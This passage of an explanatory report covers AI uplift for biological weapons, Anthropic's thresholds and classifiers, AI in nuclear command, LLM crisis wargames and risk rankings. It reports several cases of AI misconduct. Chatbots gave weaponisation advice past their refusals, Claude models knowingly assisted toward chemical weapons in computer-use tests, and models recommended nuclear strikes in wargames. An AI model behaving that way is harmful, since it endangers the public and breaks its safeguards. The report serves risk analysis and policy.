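Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent) completed the core tasks, a difference far too small to mean anything. AI users did better at growing cells (69 percent succeeded, against 55 percent) and got further through the intermediate steps of nearly every task. Pooling all the results, the researchers estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single chatbot.

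The trial is better at ruling out a huge effect than at detecting a modest one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. With so few successes, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, so the trial did not measure whether AI helps with that step.

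### Was it the hands or the advice?

Sceptics took the trial as evidence that tacit knowledge matters, meaning skill that people acquire by practice and cannot easily get from text. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that releasing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. A researcher has to work out why a delicate experiment failed and what to change next time.

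In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (November 2026) offered another explanation. They and their colleagues at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the think tank RAND went back through the participants' notebooks and chat logs. One task began with choosing the right components and method from what the laboratory supplied, which needed no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 AI users who reached this step as having chosen correctly. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those (41 percent) succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

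If all 60 had started from a workable combination and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished the task, twice the actual number. That is a generous estimate, because the people who chose well were probably also more careful or able in the laboratory, and it covers only one of the five tasks. Still, it means the trial's small effect partly reflects the mid-2025 models it tested, which are now well out of date.

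The SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak, with four colleagues, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026). They argue that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so an attacker's inexperience is a poor safeguard. The trial gives them some support, since more than half the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which its designers had expected to be hard. But hardly anyone completed the whole sequence, and a real attacker would then have to produce a dangerous amount and deliver it.

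Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a former biologist, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The trial's range includes a doubling but not a tripling, and its central estimate is lower than either. However, the trial and Anthropic's tests measured somewhat different things. Anthropic's tests at the time mostly had people write plans, and a better plan doesn't necessarily lead to a working experiment.

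Amodei worries more about who gets the help. Until now, the people with the skill to build a biological weapon have mostly had careers and other reasons not to build one. In a passage that Transformer quotes, he writes that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". Even so, intelligence may not remove every barrier. Judging by the trials so far, AI removes much of the knowledge barrier but does little to improve a beginner's chance of completing the practical work. Nobody has measured its effect on production or delivery, and nobody could do so ethically with a real weapon.

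### Thresholds at the laboratories

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their precautions without proof that their models were dangerous, because they could no longer rule out that the models would help people with little scientific training make biological weapons.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a safety document published with their release in September, sets out two thresholds for how much a model could help people build chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whose expertise a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, though it says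 it can't be sure, and has concluded that it hasn't reached CB-2.

Mythos 5.1 scored 58 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory problems. Experts average 22 percent, and novices using 2025 models scored 28 percent in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

Anthropic also asked specialists to work through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it was as good as a knowledgeable specialist, a third gave it 0, and nobody gave it a 4. Science graduates on Anthropic's staff were asked to design a new agent with the model's help, and reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible.

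The model's failures matter most for beginners. Its first plans were over-optimistic, and some of its figures were guesses. Users who knew the subject caught these errors, but beginners carried them forward. Joe Torres, who helped run the Active Site trial, described the same problem in 2025 models, which gave quick, plausible answers that were wrong.

Anthropic has since released a stronger version, Mythos 5.2, and again concluded that it does not reach CB-2. In one exercise on viruses that attack bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the allotted 16 hours without the model, but no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the conclusion but complains that Anthropic has never said what result would change it. The complaint seems fair, because a threshold that rests on the phrase "functionally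 substitute" lets the company decide whether a model has crossed it after seeing the scores. In August 2026 Anthropic also narrowed the wording of its threshold for new weapons, which had covered models that significantly help an attacker, according to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

### Why a disease is the worse case

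Anthropic's thresholds group chemical and biological weapons together, but the two differ greatly in the most harm they could do. A chemical weapon harms only the people it reaches, so killing twice as many takes roughly twice as much of it. In the First World War, armies backed by whole industries killed about 90,000 people with gas in four years. Maas and colleagues set the threshold for a global catastrophe at a million deaths across several regions, and a chemical attack on that scale would be an enormous undertaking even for a state.

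An infectious disease spreads from person to person, so the size of the attacker's stock matters only at the start. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to about a thousand new cases in the tenth round of infection and about a million in the twentieth. Immunity, vaccines and people staying at home reduce the number of people each case infects, and once that number falls below one, the outbreak dies out. But the first few rounds may pass before anybody notices. Transformer gives the example of smallpox, which killed an estimated five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520. Most of that spread was accidental, and the Aztecs had no immunity or vaccine, so their death toll is not a forecast for a modern outbreak.

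Some biological weapons, such as anthrax, behave more like poisons because they hardly ever spread between people. The catastrophic cases all involve diseases that do spread. These are bad weapons for most purposes because they would spread back to the attacker's own country. That deters governments and any group with a population to protect, but it would do less to deter a sect that welcomed the end of the world, as Aum did.

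Aum's deadliest attack killed 13 people, so doubling the chance of another like it would add only a few expected deaths. Doubling the chance of a deliberate pandemic could add far more, even if the starting chance is tiny. Nobody knows the starting chance, which is needed to convert a figure such as 1.4 into expected deaths.

### Refusals and filters

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but refusals alone have not proved reliable. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with potential for misuse, despite the safeguards. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that biosecurity experts who test chatbots for the companies told the New York Times in April 2026 that several chatbots had given them detailed advice on turning pathogens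 into weapons. One of the experts, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, said a chatbot had answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. The companies replied that the information was already public and did not enable real harm. Relman's experience is a reasonable answer to the claim that the information was already public, since knowing what to ask takes expertise. Other experts quoted in the same coverage said that an attack would still take far more than a chatbot's instructions.

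Anthropic found a similar weakness in its own models. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of help toward chemical weapons in certain tests where they operated a computer.

Anthropic therefore adds classifiers, separate programs that check requests and block dangerous ones regardless of what the main model would have done. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing before the model's release in June 2026 found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single trick that defeats all the safeguards. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* recounts that the US government made Anthropic withdraw the model three days after its release because of a jailbreak. Mowshowitz does not connect the jailbreak to biology, but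 the episode shows that a clean test result guarantees little about a model's safeguards.

The worst failure so far came from an internal setting at Anthropic. From May 2025 to April 2026, it switched off the biological-weapons classifiers' blocking and logging on the platforms where contractors rate the answers of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic did not notice for eleven months. About 50,000 contractors had 133 million conversations with the models in that time, according to iXBT. Anthropic then had another model search the conversations. That model flagged 1,197, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams, and a closer reading of 62 found no clear malicious use, so the lapse probably did no harm.

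Strict filters also hinder useful research, because the same knowledge helps to make vaccines. Anthropic's revised rules for Fable 5 divert about 85 percent fewer biology requests to another model, mostly by letting through everyday health and education questions (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*). Questions on virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still go to a less capable model. Researchers who need fuller answers can apply through a vetting programme to use Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards.

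Anthropic says it has also blocked real users whose research could have led to biological weapons (ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026)). Such reports suggest that some people are trying to use AI to build these weapons, though "could have led to" also describes much ordinary biology. A company's classifiers protect only the models that run on its own computers, so they can't prevent misuse of a model that its developer has published for anyone to download.

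### Checks outside the chatbot

Other defences act on materials, so they work whichever model an attacker uses. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Anthropic has tested whether its models could undermine this screening. Mythos 5.1 could satisfy some of the screening criteria, but it met all the test's requirements for only one of ten pathogens. Those requirements include designing something that should work biologically. Anthropic doubts that the test is a good measure of real success, because its grading can pass designs that would not work and fail some that might. Screening also protects only when companies do it, and the rules differ between countries.

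Chemical weapons have a stronger system of control than biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical made for use as a weapon, so it already covers molecules that an AI system might design. Its inspectors visit chemical plants, and by 2023 they had verified the destruction of every stockpile that member states had declared. Their record with undeclared weapons is worse. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it declared, but the inspectors' organization later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017. The inspections are designed to find state programmes and large factories, so finding a small group working in a rented building is left to the police.

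RAND researchers conclude that no single safeguard is enough and recommend layers, including limits on access to AI models, screening of materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence. An analysis described in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) counts nine layers and distinguishes people working alone from states. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but will mostly not stop a state, which has its own scientists and suppliers, so other states have to deter it. History gives some reason to take the threat from states seriously. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which still has no inspectors, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme ever known.

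## Could military AI make nuclear war more likely?

Nuclear deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation, and it prevents war only while leaders judge correctly what the other side is doing. They may have only minutes to do so. AI could help them judge, mislead them, or leave them with less time.

### From warning to launch

Satellites are usually the first to detect a missile attack, because they can pick up the heat of the engines soon after launch. Ground radars detect the warheads some minutes later. Officers compare the signals and decide whether to report an attack. Senior commanders then brief whoever can order a launch (in the United States, the president alone), and that person chooses among prepared options. The order goes out in code to the crews of silos, submarines and bombers, who check it and fire.

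A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine could take half that. After the warning is checked, a leader might have only a few minutes to decide whether to fire before the warheads land. A British prime minister can wait, because Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, and one hidden at sea would survive an attack.

Militaries could use AI at any of these steps. It could detect missile launches in satellite data, combine intelligence reports, suggest responses, keep messages moving over damaged networks, or steer the weapon itself, as in Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone, Poseidon. An enemy could also use AI to find the missiles or attack the command network.

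### What Petrov did

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet satellite warning centre near Moscow when its computers reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very bad. Petrov reported a malfunction because he thought a real attack would begin with hundreds of missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars had detected nothing. The satellite system had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as missile exhaust.

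Petrov's role can be overstated, since he couldn't launch anything and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm. But he did what a human check is for by raising a question the software didn't account for, which was why anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles.

AI could make warning systems safer by raising fewer false alarms. But people check a reliable machine less carefully, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Suppose an old system raises 100 false alarms and officers catch 99, so one gets through. If new software raises only ten, but officers trust it more and catch only eight, two get through. If the new software raised only one false alarm and officers never questioned it, the two systems would be equally safe. New software therefore has to reduce false alarms by enough to make up for officers checking them less carefully.

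### The six pathways

Maas and colleagues describe six ways in which AI could raise the risk of nuclear war, and only one of them involves a machine deciding to launch. The Soviet Union came close to automating that decision in the late Cold War with a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Once someone had switched it on in a crisis, it could launch the Soviet arsenal almost automatically if its sensors detected signs of a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin, though a few human operators remained involved. Such a system gives leaders less reason to launch in a hurry, because they can be sure of retaliation, but it also makes a false alarm much more dangerous. Some American commentators have called for the United States to build a similar system, though senior defence officials have rejected the idea. Maas and colleagues found few states seriously interested in automating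 the launch decision.

The other pathways leave a person in charge but affect what that person knows or how long they have to decide. AI might speed up a conventional war so much that leaders have to make nuclear decisions in a hurry. This could happen even if the AI doesn't work, because a government that believes its enemy's AI is very fast may rush its own decisions.

AI could also cause problems in the systems that support nuclear forces, even if the launch system does not use it. An electricity grid, an intelligence database or a vehicle that carries warheads may use AI, and failures in such systems could leave commanders without power or information when they need it most.

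The information itself may be false. AI makes it easy to forge a recording of a general ordering an attack, and a third country or a terrorist group could use one to push two nuclear states into war. Researchers call this catalytic escalation. They call a deliberate launch based on wrong information inadvertent escalation, as a Soviet launch in 1983 would have been.

Hacking is a further danger, even if the defending side uses no AI. Many military networks carry both ordinary and nuclear messages, so an attack aimed at the ordinary ones may look like an attempt to cut off the nuclear forces. The victim may not quickly learn who attacked. In 2023 Maas and colleagues knew of no evidence that states were systematically using AI in cyberattacks. By November 2026 American officials were raising reports of attacks made with Chinese AI tools, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep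 humans in charge of military AI*.

The remaining pathway is probably the most serious. AI might help one state find the weapons that another relies on for retaliation.

### Fear for the retaliatory force

Suppose a country has 100 warheads and expects 20 to survive a surprise attack. Those 20 could destroy an enemy's largest cities, so nobody attacks. Now suppose the enemy builds cheap underwater drones that can follow submarines, and software that finds mobile missile launchers in satellite images. The country expects only two warheads to survive, and those might fail or be shot down by missile defences. In a crisis, even if neither side wants a war, the country has a reason to fire before it loses its warheads, and the enemy, knowing this, has a reason to fire first.

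In calmer times, the country could respond by building more warheads, keeping them on higher alert, or letting lower-ranking officers launch them. The last two would make an accidental launch more likely. The country might do this even if the drones were bad at finding submarines, because it can't inspect the enemy's software. A drone only watching a submarine would also look much like one preparing for an attack.

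It is doubtful whether AI can find enough of these weapons. Maas and colleagues cite an argument that there are too few reliable images of mobile launchers to train software to recognise them. An attacker would also have to find nearly all the launchers at once, because a few surviving ones might be enough for retaliation. And the defender can use AI to plan decoys and hiding places.

Ukraine's June 2025 drone operation is one recent test of how a nuclear state responds when drones destroy part of its nuclear forces. The drones hit Russian aircraft, including bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. But its missiles and submarines were untouched, so there was little doubt that it could still retaliate.

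### Machines that react to each other

In a post for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre argues that autonomous weapons could start or widen a war before anyone can stop them. An army wants its own weapons to be predictable, but when autonomous weapons fight each other, an enemy that can predict a weapon's behaviour can defeat it. Designers would therefore have reason to make their weapons faster and less predictable, and two such forces meeting at a border could behave in ways neither side had planned.

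Opposing military AI systems could escalate a conflict by reacting to one another, much as trading programs have done in finance. On May 6, 2010, programs reacting to one another's sales helped drive American share prices down by several percent within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in trading in one futures contract helped end the fall, and prices recovered most of the loss that afternoon, but two hostile armies have no equivalent of an exchange that can halt them both.

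A clash between autonomous weapons would lead to nuclear war less directly than the post implies. Drones might finish fighting in seconds, but presidents would still decide how to respond, and they might have hours or days to do it. The danger is greatest where the machines are near nuclear forces or kill many people before anyone intervenes. The automatic guns already on many warships are designed to shoot down incoming missiles, so their record is a poor guide to how two autonomous forces would behave against each other.

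### Language models in crisis games

Officials may well use a language model to summarise a crisis or suggest options, though nobody seriously proposes letting one decide on a nuclear launch. Several researchers have therefore tested what the models recommend.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention, and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

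At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, meaning one on the enemy's homeland. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of the nuclear threats and strikes. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, always under a deadline. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser step, but a rule simulating accidents raised it to the maximum. The rule gave nuclear moves a 5 to 15 percent chance of going further than the player intended.

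The game's rules probably explain much of this. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a large enough lead won the game. An exchange counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. Every game had a winner, including the three that reached all-out war. In some scenarios, the models were also told that the opportunity might not come again. A real president would think about the millions who would die, but those deaths did not directly affect the game's result. Payne concedes that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and the models are now well out of date.

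The language a model reasons in can affect its decision to launch nuclear weapons as much as the scenario does. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent gave nine models a single move in a game where only their side had nuclear weapons. The enemy could not retaliate, and Touchent told the models that the leadership expected to win. When victory was certain without a launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40 percent of English trials but in none of the Japanese ones. Five other models launched in most trials in every language. Launching always wins in this game, so the test mainly shows whether a model objects to mass killing when nobody has mentioned it. Touchent had to present the choice as a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike.

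A much larger test found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. They chose nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model.

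Some of the gap between under 2 percent and 95 percent arises because the first figure is a share of answers and the second is a share of games, and Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision had carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of the games would have included it. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the scoring and from each model's reaction to the other's last move, neither of which is part of a single multiple-choice question.

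The inconsistency of the answers may be a bigger problem for a government than their average. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. An official who asked only once could not tell whether the model would give the same answer again. Models also chose a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 percent), a difference that may partly reflect the two countries' real policies.

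None of these three studies had people play the same scenarios, so they don't show whether a model is more dangerous than the adviser it might replace. In an earlier study, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China wargame without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Even so, a model's recommendation goes to people, who may ignore it. The most important unknown is how often they would do so in a real crisis, which none of these experiments measured.

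### How small an increase would matter

Supporters of autonomous weapons often say that these weapons would save soldiers' lives. Aguirre's post weighs those lives against the risk of nuclear war. Suppose a war fought by people would kill N soldiers and have a probability Pn of leading to a nuclear war that kills M people. If robots fought instead, no soldiers would die, but the probability of nuclear war would be Py.

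- Expected deaths with soldiers: N + Pn × M
- Expected deaths with robots: Py × M
- Extra deaths with robots: (Py − Pn) × M − N

The post gives the difference as (Py − Pn)(M − N), which does not follow from the post's own two expressions. Under the printed formula, robots would be a net loss after any rise in the probability of nuclear war, but under the correct one they are a net loss only if the rise exceeds N/M. If robots save 50,000 soldiers and a nuclear war would kill a billion people, the break-even rise is 50,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000, or 0.005 percentage points.

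| Rise in the probability of nuclear war | Expected extra deaths from nuclear war | Soldiers saved | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 percentage points | 10,000 | 50,000 | 40,000 fewer deaths |
| 0.005 percentage points | 50,000 | 50,000 | No difference |
| 0.05 percentage points | 500,000 | 50,000 | 450,000 more deaths |

Aguirre thinks a nuclear war between great powers could kill up to seven billion people, which would lower the break-even point to about 0.0007 percentage points. A limited nuclear war that killed ten million would raise it to 0.5 percentage points. The post also considers a one-tenth increase in the risk of nuclear war. Even with the lowest estimate it cites for the next few decades, 0.5 percent, that increase would add 0.05 percentage points.

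Aguirre's main point therefore still holds after the correction. A rise in the probability of nuclear war from 1 percent to 1.005 percent would cancel out the saving of 50,000 lives, and nobody could measure such a rise. But because such small changes can't be measured, it is also hard to show that robots would increase the probability at all, and there is some evidence that they might reduce it.

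### Shooting down a drone

In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved a strike on Iranian targets and then called it off, saying it would kill about 150 people, which was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He probably would not have called it off if Iran had killed an American crew.

The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg has tested this in wargames with security professionals. Players whose side lost a drone retaliated less forcefully than players who lost an aircraft with people on board. If this holds in real crises, nuclear war could be less likely with robots (Py) than without them (Pn), and robots would save lives both by replacing soldiers and by reducing the risk of nuclear war. A fall of 0.05 percentage points in that risk would save another 500,000 lives in expectation, ten times the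 number of soldiers saved.

But governments may also send drones on missions that they would consider too risky for a crew, so there could be more incidents. The chance of war then depends on both numbers:

chance of nuclear war ≈ number of incidents × chance that each one leads to nuclear war

Suppose ten incidents with crewed aircraft each carry a one in 10,000 chance of ending in nuclear war, for a total risk of about 0.1 percent. If using drones instead halves the chance per incident, the total falls to about 0.05 percent. But if drones also triple the number of incidents, the total rises to about 0.15 percent. Halving the risk per incident lowers the total only if the number of incidents less than doubles.

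The wargames also cover a fairly narrow case, in which players decided how to respond to the loss of their own remotely piloted drone. A country might not show the same restraint if an adversary's autonomous weapon killed its soldiers by mistake or approached its missile submarines.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On November 16, 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The two countries had never made such a statement together. The wording comes from the White House, and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024).

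The statement covers only the launch decision. It would rule out a fully automatic Dead Hand, but both countries could still use AI to detect missiles, assess intelligence and recommend a response. A president who ordered a launch because of a false alarm from an AI system would still be complying with it. The two governments also gave up little, since neither seemed interested in automating the decision. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some promise of human control. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

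Those states have been much less willing to accept the principle when other countries propose it. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems that demands human control and oversight until nuclear weapons are eliminated. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, and China abstained. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that every nuclear weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

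At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling incidents involving AI and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If drones clashed or a warning system gave a false alarm, being able to contact the other side could give leaders a reason to wait before responding. The Chinese account of the agreement gave few details.

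Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". That goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appeared in no written statement (SI, for superintelligence, is Trump's name for AI). Neither government has said what counts as a major action or how anyone would check compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

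On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

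## How do these risks rank against one another?

How nuclear, chemical, biological and autonomous weapons rank against one another depends on the measure. Possible measures include the number of people they have already killed, the worst harm they could plausibly do, the chance of a catastrophe each year, the chance of human extinction, whether people could undo the damage, and how much good extra effort would do. People who disagree about where AI weapons belong in the ranking are often using different measures.

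### Past deaths and worst cases

| Weapon | Deaths in attacks so far | Main worst-case estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | At least 214,000, in Hiroshima and Nagasaki | One to seven billion in the first year of a war between great powers (Aguirre) |
| Chemical | About 90,000 on First World War battlefields; over two million more in Nazi gas chambers | No standard estimate; probably tens of thousands in one city |
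| Biological | Tens of thousands to several hundred thousand, mostly in Japanese attacks on China | A pandemic that kills more than a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people |
| Autonomous | Unknown, probably small | 100,000 in one city (Aguirre); extinction, at odds of about 1 percent (Turchin) |

The death toll from chemical weapons depends on what counts as an attack. Histories of chemical warfare usually leave out the people the Nazis murdered with carbon monoxide and hydrogen cyanide, because the victims were prisoners rather than enemy soldiers. If those victims are counted, chemical weapons have killed more people than nuclear and biological weapons combined. The same choice could matter for autonomous weapons. Maas and colleagues leave open the possibility that drones could kill a million people through genocide, and a tally limited to warfare might leave out those deaths.

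The nuclear worst case depends largely on nuclear winter, the theory that soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies long-range prediction, found that nuclear winter was a major source of disagreement in a tournament it held in 2022. Some participants thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that even a global nuclear war would. Nobody can test the climate models behind either view.

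Most worst-case scenarios for drones assume each drone kills at most one person. Choussat describes an attack in which that limit would not hold. A large aircraft or a missile scatters thousands of small drones over a city. Some attack people in the open, and the rest glide into buildings or land on roadsides, where they switch to a low-power sensor and wait for someone to come near. Survivors cannot leave to find food or a doctor, relief workers cannot get in, and people go on dying for weeks. Sceptics had assumed such an attack would end within minutes, when the batteries ran out. Drones that waited on the ground would last longer, but nobody has shown that cheap drones can do this in large numbers. The siege would also last for weeks only if no army could clear the streets, and a government with armoured vehicles could probably open some of them much sooner.

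Drones would do the most reversible damage. Once their batteries died, the city would still be standing and people could move back in. Rebuilding after a nuclear attack would take far longer, and nobody can recall a disease once it is spreading. But drones would be harder to give up than nuclear weapons, because they contain nothing as easy for inspectors to track as uranium or plutonium. Choussat sees no clear point in the development of drones at which governments could step in.

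### What forecasters have estimated

The best-known estimates are in the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which gives his own judgment of the chance that each danger will cause an existential catastrophe between 2021 and 2120.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger group in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. They worked in teams, read one another's arguments and could earn money for persuading others. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause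 by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. Few participants changed their minds.

| Danger | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.1% | 4% | 0.074% |

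The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were the most likely cause of a catastrophe but AI the most likely cause of extinction. Dividing their median extinction estimates by their median catastrophe estimates gives a rough idea of how deadly they expected each kind of catastrophe to be: about one in six AI catastrophes would kill nearly everyone, compared with one in 54 nuclear catastrophes. The experts ranked AI first for catastrophes too, at 12 percent against 8 percent for nuclear weapons. They put the chance of nuclear extinction at 0.55 percent, more than seven times the superforecasters' figure, probably because of the disagreement over nuclear winter.

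The pathogen figures come from a separate survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran outside the tournament's main debates because it worried that discussing pathogens could spread dangerous information.

The exact numbers should be treated with caution for several reasons. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long worried about AI, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for everything else, so part of each estimate may reflect the person's general outlook. The wording of a question can matter even more. When the institute surveyed the public, asking for odds ("one in so many") instead of a percentage lowered the estimates of extinction by a factor of about a million. The experts and superforecasters were probably less swayed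 by wording than the public, but nobody measured by how much.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate, so the results did not settle which group to trust. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. When they estimated AI risk in 2022, they expected weaker systems than those that were later built, and they might well give higher figures now.

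In 2025, RAND scientists examined particular ways AI might kill everyone and asked whether each could really do so, without assigning a probability. The study's lead author, Michael Vermeer, described the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. They concluded, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, that extinction through AI is possible but extremely difficult, that nuclear war is an unlikely way for it to happen, and that pandemics are a bigger threat. Even a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave about 800,000 alive.

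We can learn very little about AI weapons from these estimates. Ord's 10 percent concerns AI systems that do not share human values and escape control. The tournament had questions about AI and about nuclear weapons, but no separate figure for autonomous weapons or for AI in nuclear command. RAND considered whether AI could use nuclear weapons to wipe out humanity, so it left out a war that kills a hundred million people but not everyone. Only Turchin's 1 percent concerns autonomous weapons, and it is one author's guess.

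These risks are hard to rank partly because their categories overlap. The 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* classes nuclear weapons as powerful weapons, and AI and engineered biology as emerging technologies. An AI weapon fits both categories, so an estimate for either one may omit AI weapons or include them without explicit mention.

### Nuclear weapons, last and first

Nuclear weapons rank last by deaths in attacks since the end of 1945, but first on another reasonable measure. Nuclear attacks have killed nobody in that period. Iraq's gas attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja killed up to 5,000 people in 1988, and letters containing anthrax killed five in the United States in 2001. Autonomous weapons may have killed some people in Libya and Gaza.

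The second measure is expected deaths. The superforecasters gave a 4 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity, at least 800 million people, between 2022 and 2100.

0.04 × 800,000,000 = 32,000,000 expected deaths

32,000,000 ÷ 78 years ≈ 410,000 expected deaths a year

An attack like Halabja every year would kill 5,000 people annually, about one eightieth as many. By the superforecasters' figures, nuclear weapons also rank above engineered pathogens and AI on this measure, assuming a catastrophe of each kind would kill a similar number of people.

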